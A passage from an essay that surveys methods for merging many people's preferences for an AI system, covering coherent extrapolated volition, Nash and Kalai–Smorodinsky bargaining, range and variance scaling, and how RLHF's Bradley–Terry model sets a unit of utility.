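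Suppose vegans are 1% of the population and use all their influence on this question, while everyone else uses 1% of theirs on the other side. The vegans win with 1% of the total influence against 0.99%. This method measures how much people care by what they give up elsewhere, so nobody has to compare emotions. But giving everyone equal influence is still a decision about how much each person's wishes should count. A person with only one wish can put all their influence behind it, however weak the wish is.

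Arbital also returns to the selfish majority, now 90%, and supposes that they would gain enough from owning slaves to win even in such a parliament. It proposes this check:

- Work out what everyone's merged preferences recommend.
- Work out the merged preferences of those who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and let them accept or reject the result but not change it.
- If they reject it, merge everyone's preferences again, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
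- If the contributors reject that result as well, shut the machine down.

At each check, the machine would remove strategic considerations so that nobody rejects an acceptable result in the hope of a better one. Arbital defends leaving out the ruthless parts by arguing that, if it is acceptable to act without regard for others, those parts have no grounds to complain when others disregard them. The check would protect the future slaves if the contributors cared about them. It would also give the contributors a veto that nobody else has, although Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than anyone else.

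### Averages and neurons

Other writers tried to replace coherence with something easier to calculate. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted to keep the merging and drop most of the extrapolation. His paper *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) adapts the story in which Fred wants to kill Steve. In Goertzel's version, Fred wants to marry Susie. A machine finds that Susie reminds Fred of his mother, works out that a wiser Fred would be disgusted by this, and concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel would be extremely wary of such a machine. He thinks that people should discover their illusions for themselves, and that Fred could develop in many directions anyway.

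Goertzel's method starts from each person's present goals and beliefs, and searches for a single set that does well on four criteria:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that a short description is enough to specify it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
- There is evidence for its beliefs.

Calculating similarity requires a measure of the distance between two sets of goals, which replaces the common unit. Goertzel expects people to disagree less about these distances than about their goals. He suggests that one could also average people's distance measures, but that requires another measure of how far apart those measures are.

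Goertzel leaves open how to take the average, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose goals lie along a line, with 60 people at 0 and 40 at 10. Minimizing the average distance to everyone gives 0, the majority's position. Minimizing the average squared distance gives 4. With higher and higher powers, the result approaches 5, halfway between the groups, and it would do so even if 99 people were on one side and one on the other. Goertzel calls free parameters of this kind a feature and expects people to argue about them. He suspects that Yudkowsky's proposal would have just as many if someone wrote it out precisely.

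A commenter on his post pointed out that the method also needs to account for how important each goal is, since a minority's important desire should sometimes outweigh a majority's weaker one. Goertzel later proposed a variant because readers had confused aggregation with averaging. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, the variant seeks a "conceptual blend" of different people's values, borrowing the term from research on creativity. A good blend may be better than any average, but the description doesn't specify whose values take priority when they can't be blended.

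In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, set out conditions similar to Arrow's and argued that a machine could meet them if people's preferences had sizes as well as an order. He claimed that neuroscience had found those sizes, and that preferences have a natural unit, action potentials per second, the rate at which nerve cells fire.

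Measuring the strength of preferences within each person is not enough to escape Arrow's theorem, as Sen had shown in 1970. Firing rates would help only if we also agreed that the same rate means the same thing in two people. Wei Dai objected in the comments that the brain may well represent preferences with one particular set of numbers, but that using those numbers to compare people seems morally indefensible. If Ann and Ben accept and refuse the same gambles but Ann's neurons fire twice as fast, it is hard to see why Ann should count double. Muehlhauser answered that he didn't know how to solve this problem and had only meant to address Arrow's theorem.

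Other commenters doubted the neuroscience, or asked whether the firing rates measured what people approve of or only what they crave. One imagined an extrapolated person who multiplies all their internal numbers by 100. Their choices would stay the same, but their influence would grow a hundredfold. The top comment on a later post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), suggested that Harsanyi's theorem is more relevant here than Arrow's. This seems right, since the problem is that we lack the weights.

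### Armstrong's explicit model

Stuart Armstrong complained that people could claim almost anything about coherent extrapolated volition because nobody had defined it. He thought even a bad model would be useful, since others could improve it. In *CEV-inspired models* (2011), he suggested three steps. The machine works out what each person would choose in many hypothetical situations. If those choices are circular or violate the independence axiom, it asks the person, in simulation, how they would like to repair them. It then adds up everyone's range-scaled utilities, where 1 is what a person would get if the machine did exactly what they wanted and 0 is what they would get if it worked entirely against them.

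Commenters raised several problems with this scaling. If Alice and Bob both like cookies and Bob also hates whippings, Alice gets more of the cookies, even though nobody plans to whip anyone. Armstrong replied that one could leave out inefficient outcomes before scaling, a remedy that Gonczarowski and Segev worked out in detail more than a decade later. Another commenter noted that the scaling gives people a reason to change their own preferences. Suppose someone expects a result between 0.4 and 0.6 on their scale. If they could stop caring about differences above 0.6 or below 0.4, that stretch would become their whole range and count for five times as much.

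The model extrapolates little, since it repairs contradictions but doesn't correct most ignorance or prejudice. Some readers wanted to improve the people before looking at their preferences, or to give more weight to the desires they approve of.

A further comment proposed a way to avoid choosing the rule ourselves. We could start with any vaguely sensible rule, use it to ask people how to merge their preferences, and then repeat the process with whatever rule they pick. The commenter worried that the answer might depend on the starting point, and the example of three people and three outcomes shows that it can. Majority rule leads to A, and the range-scaled sum leads to B. If people judge the two rules only by these results, a process that starts with majority rule keeps it, because Persons 1 and 2 prefer A, and one that starts with the range-scaled sum keeps that instead, because B has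 the higher scaled total.

### Bargaining from a fallback point

One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a machine could simulate people bargaining, but said this would favour the rich and powerful. Another replied that people may be rich because they saved and let others invest their money, and might deserve some return for that. The first commenter answered that they may also have had rich parents, won the lottery or robbed someone, and that bargaining power doesn't distinguish between these sources of wealth.

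Bargaining has one great advantage, which is that it needs no common unit. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash considered people who can choose any of several outcomes, or a gamble over them, if they all agree. If they don't, they get a fallback point f. He asked for a solution that meets four conditions:

- No other outcome or gamble is better for someone and worse for nobody.
- Changing the zero point or unit of anyone's utilities makes no difference.
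- If the situation looks the same from everyone's side, everyone gains equally.
- If outcomes other than the solution and the fallback disappear from the list, the solution stays the same.

Nash proved that only one method meets them all when everyone can gain. We leave out any result that would put someone below the fallback point, and choose the one with the highest product of gains:

(u₁(x) − u₁(f)) × (u₂(x) − u₂(f)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(f))

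In the three-person example, suppose that failing to agree would be as bad for each person as their worst outcome, so everyone's fallback is 0. On the scale from 0 to 10, the products are 10 × 10 × 0 = 0 for A, 8 × 8 × 9 = 576 for B and 0 × 0 × 10 = 0 for C. B wins, and no gamble over the three outcomes does better. If we multiply Person 3's utilities by 20, all three products become 20 times as large and B still wins, so the number s, which decided the winner under the sum rule, has no effect.

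Harsanyi's theorem still applies, so the result must also maximize some weighted sum. Each person's weight is one divided by their gain, which is 1/8 for Persons 1 and 2 and 1/9 for Person 3. With these weights, the sum is 2.5 for A, 3 for B and about 1.1 for C. Under the sum rule, we need the weights before we can find the best outcome, but here we calculate them from the solution.

The fallback point now does much of the work that the weights did before. Here are the Nash solutions for three different fallback points:

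| If they fail to agree | Worth to Persons 1, 2 and 3 | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Something as bad as everyone's worst outcome | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| An equal draw decides who gets their favourite | 6.7, 6.7, 3.3 | B with a chance of 80%, otherwise A |
| A majority vote decides | 10, 10, 0 | A |

In the last row, Persons 1 and 2 already expect their favourite and have no reason to accept anything else.

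Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975. For each person, we find the largest gain they could get without putting anyone else below the fallback point. We then choose the best result in which everyone gets the same fraction of their largest gain. With a fallback of 0 in our example, the result is a gamble with a 91% chance of B and a 9% chance of A, which gives all three people about 82% of their range. With more than two people, requiring equal fractions can leave possible gains unused, so the method needs an amendment.

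The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can differ a good deal. Abram Demski's *Comparing Utilities* (2020), a survey of ways to combine people's preferences, gives an example with two dollars on the ground. Suppose Ann can reach one dollar and Ben can reach both, and they may agree on any division that gives Ann at most one dollar. If the fallback is that both get nothing and each cares only about their own money, the Nash solution gives them a dollar each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Ann 67 cents and Ben $1.33, because the most Ben could get is twice the most Ann could get. Like range scaling, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lets a possibility that nobody chooses affect the result.

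Demski also shows how bargaining rewards threats. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing one dollar, and if they fail to agree, Ann will destroy 20 of Ben's dollars at no cost to herself. Keeping his 20 dollars counts as part of Ben's gain from agreeing. The Nash solution gives Ann the whole dollar, and Kalai–Smorodinsky gives her about 95 cents. This supports the worry that bargaining favours the powerful. We could exclude threats from the fallback point, but then we would have to decide what Ann may do if they disagree, and people could still gain by changing what they want.

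### One person in a hundred

Choosing a fallback point for merging whole sets of values is harder, because people have no obvious separate actions to fall back on. A lottery with equal odds looks fair because it gives everyone the same chance of getting their way and needs no common unit of utility. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that Bostrom's original parliamentary model used this fallback, and he credited Thomas Cederborg with seeing that it could be disastrous.

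Suppose that 99 out of 100 people want the same heaven, which is worth 1 to each of them compared with nothing at all. The remaining person, Gus, would most like to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If they fail to agree, a draw picks one of them as dictator. The 99 people expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

They would rather have nothing, which is worth 0. Gus could therefore demand control of everything in the universe in return for not hurting anyone, and the others would do better to accept than to risk the draw. Gus wants the hell, so he isn't bluffing.

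If hell is k times as bad as heaven is good, the draw is worse than nothing once more than one person in k + 1 is like Gus. If k is a million, about eight thousand such people in a world of eight billion would be enough.

How much Gus gets depends on the bargaining method. If he wants nothing except the others' misery, any agreement that is better for them than the draw is worse for him, so they can't agree and the draw goes ahead. Suppose instead that he values the hell at 1, the others' heaven at 0, and having all the resources for harmless purposes at 0.5, with smaller shares worth proportionally less. The Nash solution then gives him about 3% of the resources, because the product it maximizes includes 99 gains besides his own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him about 51%, and a take-it-or-leave-it demand could get him all of them.

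Giving everyone an equal share of the resources as a fallback would not help by itself. If Gus can do 100 times as much harm with his share as another person can do good with theirs, the others again expect 0.99 − 1.00. We would also have to forbid Gus to use his share against them, which means deciding on some rights before the bargaining starts. In the comments on Demski's essay, a reader describes a purer case, a "consensus spoiler" who wants the opposite of what everybody else wants, so no change can please everyone. Demski answers that people who are forming a coalition have no reason to include him.

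Leaving things as they are as the fallback rewards whoever has the most now, though it might seem more neutral. A commenter on the Arbital page asks what someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow should do to be fair. People would reasonably object whether the dictator shared all resources equally or did nothing. The commenter adds that if the purpose is to stop people fighting over the machine, each person should get enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile, which would give researchers, investors and regulators far more than an equal vote.

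Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg's objection. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal.

The range-scaled sum has no fallback point, so Gus cannot use the draw as a threat. Heaven gets 1 from each of the 99 others and 0 from Gus, for a total of 99, while hell gets a total of 1. But having hell on the list still helps Gus, because it stretches everyone else's range. Going from heaven to nothing now lowers each of their scaled utilities by only 1/101, or 0.98 in total. Giving Gus all the resources raises his by 0.5, so heaven still wins. If hell were 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the others' total loss would be only about 0.1, and the rule would give Gus everything. Leaving out inefficient outcomes would not prevent this, since hell is Gus's favourite and therefore counts as efficient.

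### Whether altruists should count for less

Kindness creates a separate puzzle. Demski imagines five siblings who care about each other. Each has personal wishes, which we can suppose are already measured in a common unit. Four of the siblings value a unit of utility for any other sibling at 0.1 units of their own, and Primus, who is kinder, values it at 0.2.

Primus's utility depends partly on Secundus's, which depends partly on Primus's. As Demski notes, this circularity causes no trouble if each person's concern for others adds up to less than 1, but otherwise it can. For example, if Avery and Briar care only about each other's utility, and value it fully, Avery's utility could be any number, as long as Briar's is the same.

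For the siblings, the equations have one solution. When we add up the five utilities, each unit of Primus's personal wishes counts for 1.77 in the total, and each unit of a sibling's counts for 1.94. In general, if everyone values all the others equally, a person's personal wishes get a weight proportional to 1/(1 + c), where c is the value they put on a unit for someone else. A completely selfish sibling would therefore get the most weight, as Ben did when Ann was generous towards him. Demski thinks altruism should not reduce a person's weight in this way.

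The penalty shrinks if the siblings care only about each other's personal wishes, not about their wishes for others. The equations then no longer refer to each other. But if we add up the results, Primus still gets a weight of 1.4 and the others get 1.5, because he adds 0.2 to each sibling's weight and each of them adds only 0.1 to his. To make the weights equal, we would have to leave wishes about other people out of the sum, as Dworkin proposed.

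A commenter replied that Primus should count for less. When his siblings do well, he gets part of what he wants, so a group trying to satisfy everyone's preferences needs to do less for him directly. If we count only personal wishes, we ignore something he cares about. Demski accepted this last point but didn't know how to balance it against the bad incentives. He thinks of adding utilities as forming a coalition, and if a coalition gives less to people who already care about its members, selfish people do best.

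The reply seems right about the weights, since each sibling's full utility function counts once. Demski is also right about the incentive, because Primus would do better by his own preferences if the rule treated him as no kinder than the others. The commenter argued that this matters less for extrapolated preferences, because changing themselves for strategic reasons shouldn't alter what people would want on reflection. The extrapolation would then have to depend on why people changed. If Primus had taught himself to care less about his siblings because of the rule, it would have to restore the affection he gave up, but if he had grown apart from them, it would have to leave him as he was.

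## 2014 to 2022: Giving everyone the same variance

Variance scaling sets each person's unit by how widely their utilities are spread over the whole outcome set, not just by their best and worst outcomes. Philosophers developed this method for a problem a single person can have. Suppose Sophie thinks one moral theory is 60% likely to be right and another 40%, and the two disagree about what she should do. She could multiply the value each theory gives an option by the theory's probability and add the results. But the theories' values have no common unit, just as different people's utilities have none.

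William MacAskill worked on this problem in his 2014 doctoral thesis. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord later argued for variance scaling in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), mostly for moral theories but with people in mind too. The probability of a theory plays the same role as the number of people who hold certain preferences, so most of the arguments apply to both.

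The scaled utility of an outcome x is

z(x) = (u(x) − m) / σ

where m is the mean of the person's utilities over the outcome set and σ is their standard deviation. To find σ, we take the distance of each utility from the mean, square these distances, average the squares and take the square root. The average before the last step is the variance, and after rescaling it is 1 for everyone. Subtracting m doesn't affect the ranking, so a person's weight is 1/σ.

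In the three-person example, Persons 1 and 2 value A, B and C at 10, 8 and 0. The mean is 6, the squared distances from it are 16, 4 and 36, and σ is 4.32. For Person 3, σ is 4.50. If we divide each person's utilities by that person's σ and add them up, A gets 4.63, B gets 5.70 and C gets 2.22, so B wins, as it did under range scaling.

### An equal say

Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli both thought range scaling was arbitrary. Sen pointed out in 1970 that one could just as well equalize the distance from each person's worst outcome to their mean, and Sepielli later suggested the distance from the mean to the best outcome. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that we can judge such methods by whether they give equally probable theories equal influence.

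They think range scaling fails this test. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist theory that sorts all actions into permitted and forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under range scaling, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. So Sophie must not lie, even if she gives the absolutist theory only a one in a hundred million chance of being true.

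The absolutist theory prevails because almost every decision spans its full range of values, while most decisions span only a tiny part of the utilitarian range. Variance scaling corrects for this. The absolutist values all lie at the two ends of their range, so their standard deviation is large compared with the range. Most utilitarian values lie close together, so variance scaling stretches them more.

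Borda counting also uses the whole list of outcomes, but it ignores the gaps between their values. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which covers the same proposal, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give an example in which one theory values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and an equally probable one values them at 0, 90 and 100. B achieves 90% of the maximum value under each theory. Yet all three options get the same Borda score, because each theory ranks B second. They accept Borda counting for theories that only rank options, but reject it when we know how large the gaps are.

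### Distance and voting power

The first formal argument for variance scaling starts with someone who is indifferent between all outcomes. Adding that person's utilities to the total never changes the ranking of outcomes, so they have no influence. We might therefore measure other people's influence by how far their utilities are from complete indifference.

We can treat a person's utilities as the coordinates of a point. Person 1 is at (10, 8, 0), and people who are indifferent between the outcomes are at points such as (0, 0, 0) or (6, 6, 6). The indifferent point nearest to Person 1 is (6, 6, 6), where every coordinate is the mean of Person 1's utilities. The straight-line distance to it is √(16 + 4 + 36), or about 7.5. With n outcomes, this distance is √n times the standard deviation, so giving everyone the same distance from indifference means giving them the same variance.

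The result depends on how we measure distance. The same argument leads to range scaling if we use the largest difference in any single coordinate, and to a third method, based on the average distance from the median, if we add up the differences. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this reason isn't conclusive. The argument also gives no reason to think that any of these distances measures influence over a choice.

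The second argument deals with influence directly. Political scientists measure a voter's power by the chance that her vote decides the election, assuming that all combinations of other votes are equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about what other people want, and we add a tiny amount of weight to Ann's preferences:

- This can change the choice between two outcomes only if their totals are almost tied. The chance that the added weight is enough to change it is proportional to the gap between Ann's utilities for the two outcomes.
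- If it does change the choice, Ann gains an amount equal to that gap.
- Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap.

The squared gap, averaged over all pairs of outcomes, is exactly twice the variance. So for a little extra weight to bring everyone the same expected gain, everyone must have the same variance. If we considered only Ann's chance of changing the result and not how much she gained, we would have to equalize the average gap instead, which is called mean difference scaling.

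This is a better argument, but it doesn't show that one person's gain is really as large as another's. The gains are measured in units that the method itself sets, and the only requirement is that the same units be used both for making the choice and for measuring people's say. The argument also assumes that we don't yet know people's preferences. Once we do, we may find that Ann is in a permanent minority and that extra weight would almost never help her.

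The paper leaves open what variance scaling is for. It could be a claim about how strong preferences really are, a fair way to limit the influence of unusually strong ones, or a convention for cases where no true comparison exists. The paper also discusses the objection that a theory has no right to an equal say, because we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. This objection doesn't apply when we merge people's preferences, but fairness between people doesn't single out one unit either. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the same preferences can allow several common units, that each unit gives different comparable utilities, and that one choice of unit leads to range scaling.

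### A reward for caring about less

Suppose a list contains ten outcomes that count equally. Nora cares about only one of them, which she values at 1, and values the rest at 0. Bert values five outcomes at 1 and five at 0. Both have the same range. In general, if someone values a share p of the outcomes at 1 and the rest at 0, their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Nora's is therefore 0.3 and Bert's is 0.5, so Nora gets 5/3 of Bert's weight. Her advantage grows with the list:

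| Outcomes | Nora's standard deviation | Bert's standard deviation | Nora's weight relative to Bert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 |

This is arguably fair, because Nora's preference gets a lot of weight but rarely affects a choice. If a machine made many choices between random pairs from the list of a million, Nora's favourite would come up in about one choice out of 500,000, while Bert would care about half of them.

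But the machine might make a single choice from the whole list. Suppose Nora lives with 499 people who have Bert's preferences, and her favourite is one of the half million outcomes that they value at 0. Choosing it over an outcome they like lowers each of their utilities by 2 on the new scale, or 998 in total, and raises Nora's by 1,000. The machine picks Nora's favourite because she is indifferent between the other 999,999 outcomes. Under range scaling, two people like Bert could outvote her. The choice of scale has made Nora a utility monster, though nothing in the example suggests that she wants her favourite very badly.

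*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats a gain for everyone as an important requirement for a compromise, and gives an example in which variance scaling leaves one of two parties expecting to lose. The 499 people would likewise be better off refusing Nora's terms.

The same feature can protect someone who dreads one future and is indifferent between all the others. That person also has a standard deviation of 0.001, so a small religious group could block a future its members find unbearable. Yudkowsky wanted blocking to be easier than steering, and this would be one way to achieve it. But variance scaling would give just as much weight to someone who only mildly disliked one future and had no other preferences. Nora's advantage and this protection come from the same formula, so we can't keep one without the other unless we change which outcomes count or how much they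 count.

### How much each outcome counts

Variance scaling also lets an outcome that nobody would choose affect the result. If we add outcome D, which Person 3 values at −20 and the others at 0, the standard deviations become 4.56 for Persons 1 and 2, and 12.05 for Person 3. A then beats B by 4.39 to 4.26.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) found the same effect in trained agents. Their agents moved around small grid worlds in which a runaway trolley was about to hit several people. An agent could do nothing, or divert the trolley so that it hit one person instead. Under one theory, all harm counted; under the other, only harm that the agent caused. Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action, which had a value of −300 under the first theory and −10 under the second. Doomsday was never the preferred action under either theory, but adding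 it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, because it widened the spread of the first theory's values much more than the second's.

Variance scaling did better in another of their tests, in which the agent could also choose a compromise between the two theories' favourite actions. With variance scaling, the agent chose the compromise when the theories were about equally probable. The researchers compared this with a system that gives each theory a budget of votes, much like the budget of influence in Bostrom's parliament. Under that system, all of each theory's votes went to its own favourite action, and the favourite of the slightly more probable theory won outright.

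So far, every outcome has counted equally. We could instead give each outcome a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and use these to calculate the mean and the variance. Mathematicians call such a set of weights a measure. If D gets a weight of 10% and A, B and C get 30% each, B wins again, by 4.58 to 4.47. A wins only if D's weight is above about 14%. Under range scaling, D changes the result however small its weight is.

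This makes variance scaling much less sensitive to rare extremes. Suppose there are a million futures, and Ann values half of them at 1 and half at 0. If we add one hellish future that she values at −100, her range becomes 101 times as wide, so range scaling cuts her weight to less than a hundredth of what it was. Her standard deviation rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, so variance scaling cuts her weight by 2%.

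A measure also works for preferences with no upper limit, where range scaling fails. Suppose Ben values every year of life equally, and the measure gives a share of 1/2 to a life of one billion years, 1/4 to two billion, 1/8 to three billion, and so on. There is no best outcome, but the standard deviation is about 1.4 billion years. This works only if the shares fall quickly enough as lives get longer. If the length of the life doubled at each step instead, Ben's utility would have an infinite mean and no standard deviation.

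But somebody has to choose the measure. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest using the decision-maker's prior probabilities, the ones she would assign before seeing any evidence, so that learning something new does not change the scale. With many people, everyone would need the same measure even if their priors differed. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that we need shared probabilities to merge people's preferences anyway, as the example of Carl and Dan's duel showed. But here the probabilities would also determine people's weights in choices that involve no uncertainty.

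In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) finds it implausible that what we should do now depends on the probabilities we started with. He also cites Pivato's complaint that the authors give no independent reason for using a measure. This seems a serious gap, because D's share decides whether A or B wins, and the idea of an equal say does not determine what that share should be.

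### Duplicates and irrelevant details

Stuart Armstrong worked on these methods with MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, but came to a less favourable view of variance scaling. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* applies three tests to five methods:

| What we make equal for everyone | Reversed preferences | Duplicated options | Irrelevant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best (range scaling) | passes | passes | passes |
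| Mean to best | fails | fails | passes |
| Worst to mean | fails | fails | passes |
| Variance | passes | fails | fails |
| Mean difference | passes | fails | fails |

A method passes the first test if reversing someone's preferences leaves their unit unchanged. It passes the second if listing the same option twice makes no difference. Range scaling passes the second test because a duplicate can't be better than the best option or worse than the worst, but a duplicate can change the mean and the variance. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, four options have values of 18, 16, 6 and 0 under one theory, and 10, 4, 4 and 22 under another. Both theories have a variance of 54. The last option turns out to come in two versions, such as flicking a switch left or right, which are equally good under each theory. If we count both versions, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so equalizing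 them gives the second theory less weight relative to the first than it had before.

A measure solves this problem if the two versions split the original option's share between them. Gustafsson objects that such a measure doesn't help when a new option becomes available that every theory values exactly like an existing one. The new option has its own share, so it still changes the variance. The objection is less worrying if the list contains all possible futures from the start, because any new duplicate is then a finer description of a future already on the list.

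The third test concerns details that nobody cares about. Suppose the machine will have to answer a question that matters only to Ann if a coin lands heads, and one that matters only to Ben if it lands tails. Each question has a good answer, worth 1 to the person concerned, and a bad answer, worth 0. A plan specifies the machine's answer to each question, so there are four plans. If all four count equally, Ann's and Ben's expected utilities each have a standard deviation of 0.25.

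Now suppose that, if the coin lands heads, the machine also detects whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, with each colour equally likely. There are now eight plans, because the machine could answer Ann's question differently for each colour. In half of them, it gives her the good answer for one colour and the bad answer for the other, which puts her at her mean. Her standard deviation falls to 0.18 while Ben's stays at 0.25, so she gets about 1.4 times his weight. Her best, worst and mean haven't changed, so the first three methods pass.

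Armstrong considers this a big worry, because we could no longer set irrelevant facts aside when working out people's weights. A defender of variance scaling could choose a measure that assigns zero to plans in which the answer depends on the star. But this requires knowing in advance which details are irrelevant, and there are a great many of them.

Despite the table, Armstrong finds mean-to-best scaling the most appealing method. The mean is the utility a person could expect if the machine chose at random, so the distance from the mean to the best is how much a machine serving only that person could achieve. Armstrong doubts that the worst outcome should matter, and thinks that counting it may invite extortion. In our example, mean-to-best scaling keeps B ahead of A even after we add D, by 3.79 to 3.64.

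But this method gives much more weight to someone who dreads one outcome than to someone who loves one. With ten equally weighted outcomes, someone who values one at 1 and the rest at 0 has a mean utility of 0.1, which is 0.9 below the best. Someone who values one at 0 and the rest at 1 has a mean of 0.9, which is only 0.1 below the best, and so gets nine times the weight. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject the method because it treats these mirror-image preferences so differently.

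A comment on Armstrong's post offers a different way to choose the measure, which is to imagine picking a theory at random and doing what it likes best. For people, each outcome's share would be its chance of winning a random dictatorship. This has some attractive results:

- A gets a share of 2/3 and C gets 1/3, so all three people have the same standard deviation and B wins the sum.
- D gets no share because it is nobody's favourite. If one enemy of Person 3 liked it best, it would get a share of only one in eight billion in a world of that size.
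- Nora gets the same weight as each of her 499 neighbours, because the outcomes she is indifferent between no longer reduce her variance by their sheer number.

The measure then comes from people's preferences rather than from whoever draws up the list. It still depends on which people are counted, so Dr. Evil's copies would change everyone's weights in addition to casting their own votes.

### When a series of choices leaves everyone worse off

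We must also decide whether to calculate the scale once, over all the choices that might arise, or again for every choice. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to calculate it once. As with range scaling, recalculating for each pair of options amounts to majority rule, so it can lead to cycles. It also treats every decision as equally important to every theory, although whether to tell a small lie may matter a great deal to a Kantian and hardly at all to a utilitarian. MacAskill and colleagues, however, tentatively prefer to recalculate, partly because nobody can say where an option lies among all possible options.

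Gustafsson found a further problem with recalculating. Suppose Sophie thinks two theories are equally likely. She is about to read a paper that will make one of them 60% likely, but she doesn't know which. What she then has to choose between depends on what she reads:

| | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper favours theory 1: extreme option | 5 | 1 |
| Paper favours theory 1: compromise | 4 | 4 |
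| Paper favours theory 2: extreme option | 1 | 5 |
| Paper favours theory 2: compromise | 4 | 4 |

Each case has two options, so variance scaling gives both theories the same gap in value between them, and the more probable theory determines the choice. Sophie takes the extreme option whatever she reads.

Suppose theory 1 is true. The paper has a 60% chance of favouring it, so the expected value of Sophie's plan on theory 1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 she would get by always choosing the compromise. The numbers for theory 2 are the same, so her plan is worse whichever theory is true. We can show this without comparing values between theories.

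The same argument works against range scaling and Borda counting if we also recalculate those for each choice. It may seem odd that Sophie's options depend on what she reads, so Gustafsson gives a longer example in which they don't, and the result is the same.

People don't become more or less probable, but we can produce a similar result by having a different person lose each time. Suppose the machine decides on three proposals one after another, and each person's gains and losses add up:

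| | Kim | Lee | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| Proposal 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Proposal 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each decision has two options, to accept or reject the proposal. After rescaling, a loss of 3 counts the same as a gain of 1, so every proposal passes by two to one. All three people end up worse off than if the machine had rejected every proposal. Unlike the earlier votes on dividing 100 pounds, this example has no cycle, and no single step wastes money.

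This can't happen if we keep the weights fixed. Whatever positive weights we give Kim, Lee and Max, the weighted totals of the three proposals add up to minus the sum of the weights, which is negative, so at least one proposal has a negative total and fails. Gustafsson similarly concludes that even an arbitrary exchange rate between moral theories protects us from plans that are worse on every theory, provided we never change it.

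One way to fix the weights is to apply variance scaling to whole plans at the start. Kim's, Lee's and Max's utilities have the same standard deviation over the eight possible plans, so they get equal weights and the machine rejects every proposal. Gustafsson objects that our choice between the remaining options would then depend on options we can no longer reach. He also sees no reason to give the starting point special authority, and points out that sticking to the plan would require Sophie to ignore what she has read.

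The other way is to use a measure to fix the scale over all possible choices. This version avoids his objection to recalculating, but not his complaints about the measure.

A special starting point is easier to defend for extrapolated preferences than for Sophie. If the machine works from what people would want after all their learning and reflection, it should have little new moral evidence to ignore. It could then calculate the weights once and use them for every decision.

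That becomes harder if people keep changing. If Nora later came to care about half of the million futures, fixed weights would still give her 500 times as much weight as Bert. Recalculating the weights would remove this advantage but allow a series of choices that leaves everyone worse off. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows a similar difficulty for moral theories, which is that if their weights can vary freely enough with the context, a broad class of rules will sometimes go against a preference that all the theories share.

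## 2023 to 2026: What models trained on pooled choices add up

AI companies already merge many people's preferences when they train language models. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers pool these choices and use them to train a reward model, a program that gives every possible answer a score. They then adjust the language model to give higher-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

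The annotators state what they prefer now, so their choices cannot show what they would want if they knew more. The choices may not even show what the annotators want for themselves. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers typically ask whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not which answer the annotator would like to receive. But the choices do show how a merging rule works when real people disagree and their utilities have no common unit, which would still be missing if the annotators were wiser.

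### How noise becomes a unit

Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. In this model, people don't always choose the answer they prefer, but they do so more often when they prefer it by more:

chance of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

Someone who values both answers equally picks x half the time. They pick x 73% of the time if it is better by 1, 88% if it is better by 2, and more than 99% if it is better by 5.

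Doubling someone's utilities doesn't change their choices between gambles, but in this model it makes their choices between answers more consistent. The noise in a person's choices therefore sets the unit of utility, much as Edgeworth wanted noticeable steps of happiness to do. If Ann and Ben each choose x over y 73% of the time, the model gives both of them a utility difference of 1. But Ann may be a careful reader who barely minds which answer she gets, while Ben minds a great deal and keeps misreading the question. Pooling their choices treats their preferences as equally strong because their choices are equally noisy.

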